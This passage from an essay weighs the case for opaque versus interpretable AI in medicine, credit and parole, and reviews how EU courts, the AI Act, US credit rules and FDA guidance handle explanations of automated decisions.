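These experiments show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that interpretability would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common types of explanation, such as scores for each input variable, have done little to improve decisions. He suggests that these methods fail to make the systems understandable, so the studies are little evidence about the effect of real understanding. He may be right, but this makes his view hard to test, since he could say the same of any explanation that doesn't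 help. Some evidence does support him. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check reduced overreliance. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate, and those who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as before.

Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, interpretable system. The apartment-price experiment also somewhat weakens their argument, because people followed a readable two-variable model no more closely than a hidden eight-variable one. Their argument is best read as a warning about what to measure.

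Defenders can accept that warning and reply that a hospital should test the doctors and the model together and count the patients who get better, which is close to what MASAI did. London asked for trials that compare a system with current care on outcomes that matter to patients. If an opaque model outperforms current care in such a trial, the objection about doctors' behaviour no longer applies to it, at least for doctors like those in the trial. Buijsman also concedes this.

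### The right to argue back

Other critics think that people can be owed an explanation even if it wouldn't improve the results. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. According to Buijsman, this has a forward-looking part and a backward-looking part. People need to know how a system of rules works so that they can plan their lives within it, and they need to be able to hold someone responsible when a decision is mistaken or unfair. For example, a borrower needs to know what lenders look for so that she can prepare her application, and if the bank refuses her, she needs to know why so that she can point out any mistake.

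The philosopher John Rawls regarded a criminal trial as an imperfect procedure because even a fair trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Buijsman interprets Rawls as holding that a procedure is just if it gives the right result often enough, and he attributes the same view to defenders of opaque models. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie disagree. They say that defendants should have the chance to be heard and to present evidence even when the court could reach the right verdict without it. If a network could identify guilty people from their files more accurately than any jury, many people would still object to convicting someone without a hearing, and the network's accuracy wouldn't address their objection.

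Defenders of opaque models reasonably reply that people can contest a system without understanding how it works inside. A bank can publish what its model is designed to predict, what data it uses, how often it is wrong and for whom. Buijsman has proposed this kind of openness himself, and thinks it gives people a good basis for challenging the use of a system. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that developers can also find and reduce discrimination without explaining the model, by comparing results between groups.

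This still doesn't much help an individual applicant whom the bank has refused. A counterfactual can help her if the bank has the wrong figure for her debts. But if she accepts that all the facts are right and thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, she can't answer its reasoning unless someone tells her what it was.

The case for tolerating opacity is stronger in cancer surgery than in parole decisions, even though both are high-stakes. A cancer patient and her surgeon both want the tumour gone, and she has little to gain from arguing with him if his results are better than anyone else's. But a prisoner and a parole board may want different things, and a prisoner such as Glenn Rodriguez needs grounds to challenge a wrong score.

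### Are people any easier to explain?

Courts and hospitals rely on human judgment every day, although nobody can inspect the brain processes behind it. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of AI apply a double standard. They think many proposed rules would demand more transparency from AI than anyone demands from people, and more than is necessary. Hatherley and colleagues quote a remark by Zerilli's group that people are often mistaken about their real motives, and that the stories they make up afterwards hide the mistake.

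Psychologists have good evidence for the point about motives. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. They think they understand a person's decision better than an algorithm's even when they can explain neither, partly because they assume that the other person thinks as they do.

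Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and trouble breathing at night, comes to see her, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He suspects she based the diagnosis on his eyebrows, since she kept looking at them. Mary can't settle the question, because she may not know. Søgaard points out that this is less of a problem with a network, because every step of its calculation is explicit and could be printed out.

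The printout would be of little use to Eric, for the same reasons that people doubt whether anyone can understand a network. But anyone with access to the network can run it again, which is more useful. An auditor could change only the eyebrows in Eric's photograph and see whether the diagnosis changed. Nobody can put Mary back in the same state of mind and show her Eric with thin eyebrows. In this respect a network is less opaque than a doctor, but only if its vendor lets outsiders test it.

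Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022. As Ross summarises their view, there may well be a double standard, but it is appropriate to expect more of AI. One reason to expect more is scale. Mary's mistake affects her own patients, and other doctors, who have had different experiences, may not repeat it. If hundreds of hospitals use the same network, its mistake can affect patients in all of them at once.

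Another difference, Buijsman observes, is that when people explain a decision, others can judge the explanation, even if it doesn't accurately describe what went on in the decider's head. A judge may refuse bail because she is in a bad mood, but if she writes that the defendant has missed three court dates, his lawyer can show that he missed only one, and a higher court can overturn the decision. That process is still useful despite Nisbett and Wilson's findings, because it tests whether the stated reasons support the decision, not whether they caused it.

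Someone could write reasons like a judge's to accompany a network's output, and an appeal court could assess them in the same way. But if the court rejected them, the network would carry on as before, whereas a judge is expected to apply the ruling in the next case. People are poor at reporting what moved them, which weakens any demand that AI have perfect self-knowledge, but somebody still needs to give reasons and stand by them.

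### What the public prefers

If patients and defendants bear the risk, their preferences should count for something. In studies reported in 2022 by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, members of the public valued interpretable AI in a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they tended to choose accuracy, and were more likely to do so when the stakes were high.

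The kind of decision seems to matter too. In 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published a study of two citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss a question at length before giving a verdict. Hatherley and colleagues report that the jurors were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings, and they read this as support for London's claim that patients care more about whether something works than about how it works.

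These findings suggest that many people would choose Hinton's AI surgeon. They are weaker support for opaque models in general, because the researchers told people they had to choose between accuracy and an explanation. Hospitals and courts often don't face that choice when they use tables of data, such as criminal records. People answering a survey also imagine themselves as typical patients, and Crawford's reply is about those who aren't. Defendants also have a right to answer the case against them, and a majority of other people can't waive it for them.

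### Keeping the model away from the final decision

Buijsman proposes a compromise in which an opaque system helps with a decision but doesn't make it, so that a person can explain the outcome without mentioning the system. He gives three examples:

- A health insurer's system pays straightforward claims automatically. It sends all the others to an employee, who decides without any advice from the system and can tell the customer why a claim failed.
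- A system for sepsis suggests which tests would reduce the doctor's uncertainty most, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results.
- In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and a suspicion from either led to further checks.

These arrangements avoid many of the problems with careless or mistrustful users, since nobody has to decide whether to overrule a machine. They also let people dispute a decision with a person. But the opaque system still affects how people are treated. If the insurer's system rarely recognises valid claims from one group of customers, those customers will wait longer for their money, and employees who are told that a claim is "complicated" may look for reasons to refuse it. The insurer would have to compare waiting times and refusals between groups to find out whether this was happening.

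The compromise doesn't help with the surgeon either. The AI system removes the tumour itself instead of giving advice that a person can consider separately, so the patient has to accept its opacity or go to someone else.

### Conditions that both sides accept

Defenders and critics of opaque models disagree less than their titles and slogans suggest about what a hospital should do before using one. London wants developers to test a system on the exact task it will perform, with data from varied places, and then compare it with current care in trials that follow patients. That would satisfy much of what Hatherley and colleagues ask for, because such trials include the doctors' reactions. Addressing Holm's warnings about bias and Crawford's question about the 10% requires separate results for different groups. London also wants hospitals to keep checking a system after adopting it, since patients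 and practices change.

Both sides can also accept that an interpretable model is preferable when it performs as well as an opaque one. Ross allows an opaque process only if a transparent one couldn't do the task equally well, taking fairness and speed into account. London objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, so his objection doesn't apply when the two models are equally accurate. Ross then asks whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the task. She thinks people have to make that judgment themselves, because there is no formula for weighing a missed cancer against an unfair refusal.

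An AI surgeon could meet all these conditions. Its results are visible within a few years, it is meant to achieve what the patient wants, and a trial could show for whom it works. Hardly anyone in this debate would make it illegal. A secret formula for parole fails several of the conditions, since a readable formula works as well and the board never learns what the people it keeps in prison would have done if released. The remaining disagreement is about a model that is better than any readable one and makes decisions a person may want to contest. Vredenburgh would give that person a right to an explanation, while Durán and Jongsma would accept proof that the model is reliable.

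## What the law says when a model is too complex to explain

Some people in the European Union and the United States have a legal right to reasons for a decision, so courts and regulators have already had to decide part of this dispute. In credit, European judges and US regulators have both rejected the argument that a model's complexity excuses a company from explaining it, although the US regulator later withdrew the document in which it had said so most plainly.

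### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

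The company had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, but it had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough.

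CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

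When a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how scholars argued for years about whether these words create a right to an explanation. In 2017 Goodman and Flaxman said the right existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. Selbst and Powles replied that the various rights, taken together, required explanation in practice. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people do have "a genuine right to an explanation".

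The right also applies to many companies that only supply a score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But this part of the GDPR does not cover a decision by a doctor who considers a network's advice and then makes up her own mind.

### Why a formula is not enough

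The Court of Justice held that a company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. It can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges derived this standard from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons.

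The judges added that the complexity of the operations doesn't relieve the company of this duty. The Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice of the European Union non-binding advice, had reached the same conclusion. He quoted earlier guidelines from European data protection regulators, which state that "complexity is no excuse for failing to provide information to the data subject".

This ruling rejects the assumption behind step 2 of the argument from size, that understanding a model means processing its parameters. The court accepted that a complex formula would not help CK but still required an explanation. The experiment with apartment prices supports the court's view that such a formula would not help. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), an analysis by lawyers, mentions similar research from the UK's Financial Conduct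 Authority, in which people who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that even a company's source code, weights and training data would not give users knowledge they could act on.

The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, considers this a good method and compares it with the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. Wachter had denied that the right to an explanation existed, but the court recognised it and suggested an explanation close to the kind she favours.

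CK also had reason to doubt that the company's account was true. The Advocate General wanted people to receive enough information to verify that the stated method and criteria really led to the result. The judges didn't repeat that standard, but they said the company must explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had reported to CK. An explanation would therefore not satisfy the law, however clear it was, if it described a calculation the company hadn't performed.

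### Trade secrets go to a court or regulator

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

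This procedure deals with secrecy separately from complexity. Under a rule like this, a judge could have examined the COMPAS weights that Glenn Rodriguez could not obtain. But Data Protection Report questions whether every authority has the expertise to understand a technical secret or the means to keep it safe.

### What the ruling leaves open

Dun & Bradstreet's defence was secrecy, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the company couldn't explain its own score. The court therefore didn't have to decide what a lender must do if its developers don't know how their model reaches a decision. Data Protection Report says it isn't clear what such a lender would have to provide. It adds that the kind of explanation the court suggested could be slow and expensive to produce and might still be only approximate.

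Part of this problem seems manageable, because a lender can rerun its model to find out exactly whether a given change would have reversed a refusal. It is harder to tell whether a few such results amount to "the procedure and principles actually applied". The judges said only that the Vienna court could find this sort of information sufficient in a case like CK's.

The ruling does not exempt lenders that can't meet the standard. The judges did not say that such a lender must stop using the model, but that is the natural consequence if the lender has a duty it can't perform every time it refuses credit.

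### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement, and AI in products already subject to safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, its deployer.

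Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require every high-risk system to have such means.

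Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under the Act, they should also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial followed a biased model despite visible warnings, so a hospital could formally comply with this requirement and still gain little protection.

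Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers. Unlike the GDPR, the article also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. But it applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a rejected borrower has this right, while a patient whose hospital uses a diagnostic network as a medical device generally does not.

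An amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026:

| Article | Who receives the information | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 and 14, listed uses such as credit scoring | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 and 14, products such as medical devices | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | 2 August 2028 |
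| 86 | People affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives both later dates. *Article 113* of the amended Act postpones three sections of Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in another chapter and isn't among the exceptions, so the general date applies to it.

This timetable makes it unclear whether applicants can use the Article 86 right before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is mostly in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that legislators postponed other duties but not this one. Banks also depend on providers for much of the information they would need to explain a decision,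 and Article 13 doesn't yet oblige providers to supply it.

Two courts have asked the Court of Justice what Article 86 means. A Bulgarian court, hearing a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a customer, asks whether a consumer can demand the algorithm and whether a judge can order the company to hand over its source code (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The other court, in a case reported by EU Law Radar, asks whether it is enough for an expert to have checked the system's result using professional skill and experience. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May, before Article 86 applied, that neither case could yet succeed under it and that both had problems besides timing.

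If the court accepted an expert's check as an explanation, it would substitute an auditor's understanding for the customer's. The customer would know that an expert agreed with the result, but would have no reason to give when disputing it. The Act already treats auditors separately from customers, since Article 74(13) lets the authorities that enforce it see a high-risk system's source code under certain conditions, a power customers don't have.

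### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's Official Interpretations, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

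In June 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. It concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". The CFPB allowed for post hoc explanations but warned that they only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate them, and that validation may be impossible for less interpretable models.

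Identifying the principal reasons takes some judgement even for a readable model. The Official Interpretations describe two acceptable methods for a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 42:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
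| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Debt compared with income | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Recent loan applications | 20 | 22 | 25 |

The applicant scores 15 points lower on credit history and 12 points lower on debt than people who just passed. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 points on credit history and 28 on debt, so debt becomes the larger one. A lender can defend either order, so more than one main reason can be accurate.

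A deep network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to use an attribution method to estimate how much each one contributed. Some of those methods did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues tested them. A network with 20 input variables could cause this difficulty at almost any size if the variables interact strongly.

The notices also give applicants less information than the European court wants them to have. Under the Official Interpretations, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. If the factor was the age of the applicant's car, the lender must name it, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. An applicant with five credit cards who is told only that the reason was "number of credit cards" can't tell whether to close one or open another.

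### What remains after the circular's withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a second one on the proper use of its sample forms for these notices. The National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* refers to 67 withdrawn guidance documents, so this was part of a broader withdrawal of guidance and not a specific finding that complexity is an excuse. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026, still lists both circulars as withdrawn.

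The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the CFPB cannot end it by withdrawing a circular. Neither the Act nor the regulation contains an exception for complex models. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, including whether lenders are liable for practices that have unequal effects on different groups, but not to the rule on notices. Rejected applicants can also sue lenders directly.

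The withdrawal does make the law less certain in practice. Lenders have no current statement from the CFPB that being unable to explain a model is no defence, and the agency may be less inclined to pursue those that give vague reasons. A lender could also argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough. But it would have to reconcile that with the requirement to state the factors actually scored, which is hard if it can't tell how closely the approximation matches the model.

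### Can the doctor check the recommendation?

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the data it needs, the logic or methods behind it, the data used to develop it, and the validation results. The doctor should also be able to see relevant facts about the individual case, such as missing values. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the FDA interprets the law.

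Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the clinical guideline and kidney test result behind the recommendation. A doctor can check both and decide for herself. If a network shows only "high risk: 0.83", she has nothing to review. She doesn't need to follow either program's code, and publishing the network's parameters would not help her.

Software that fails this test is still legal, but it counts as a medical device subject to FDA oversight, and the developer may have to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. Opacity in medicine can therefore lead to more testing, whereas the CFPB said in its circular that a US lender may not use a model at all if the lender can't state accurate reasons.

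The exemption also doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a mammography network is a device however well its developer explains it. Urgency matters too, because a doctor with no time to review the reasons can't do so independently. As an example of a device, the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance gave a program that analyses patient data and raises an alarm for sepsis. A nurse responding to an alarm from Epic's sepsis model would hardly have had time to check its formula first, however simple it was.

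The FDA had expected exempt software to offer the doctor several options. In the 2026 revision, it says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for that recommendation.

### Reasons that a person can use

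A lender could fail these tests by disclosing too much or too little. If CK had received the complete model as a file of billions of parameters, the European court would not have accepted it as an explanation. If a US lender reported how many of its approved borrowers had repaid their loans, a rejected applicant still would not know why the lender had refused her.

Credit law in the EU and the US requires reasons that are short enough for the applicant to use and faithful to the model. The European court requires lenders to explain the principles "actually applied", and the US rules require them to give the factors actually scored. Lenders therefore can't offer a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model, but they don't have to explain the whole model. A lender that can't give such reasons can switch to a model that allows it to, and may lose little accuracy on tabular credit data.

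A lender's stated reason for refusing an applicant can be accurate and still be a bad reason. If the lender truthfully tells her that it refused her because of the age of her car, she may rightly think that a poor basis for the decision, but she can say so to the lender or a court. A regulator that sees the same reason in thousands of refusals can ask whether it hides discrimination.
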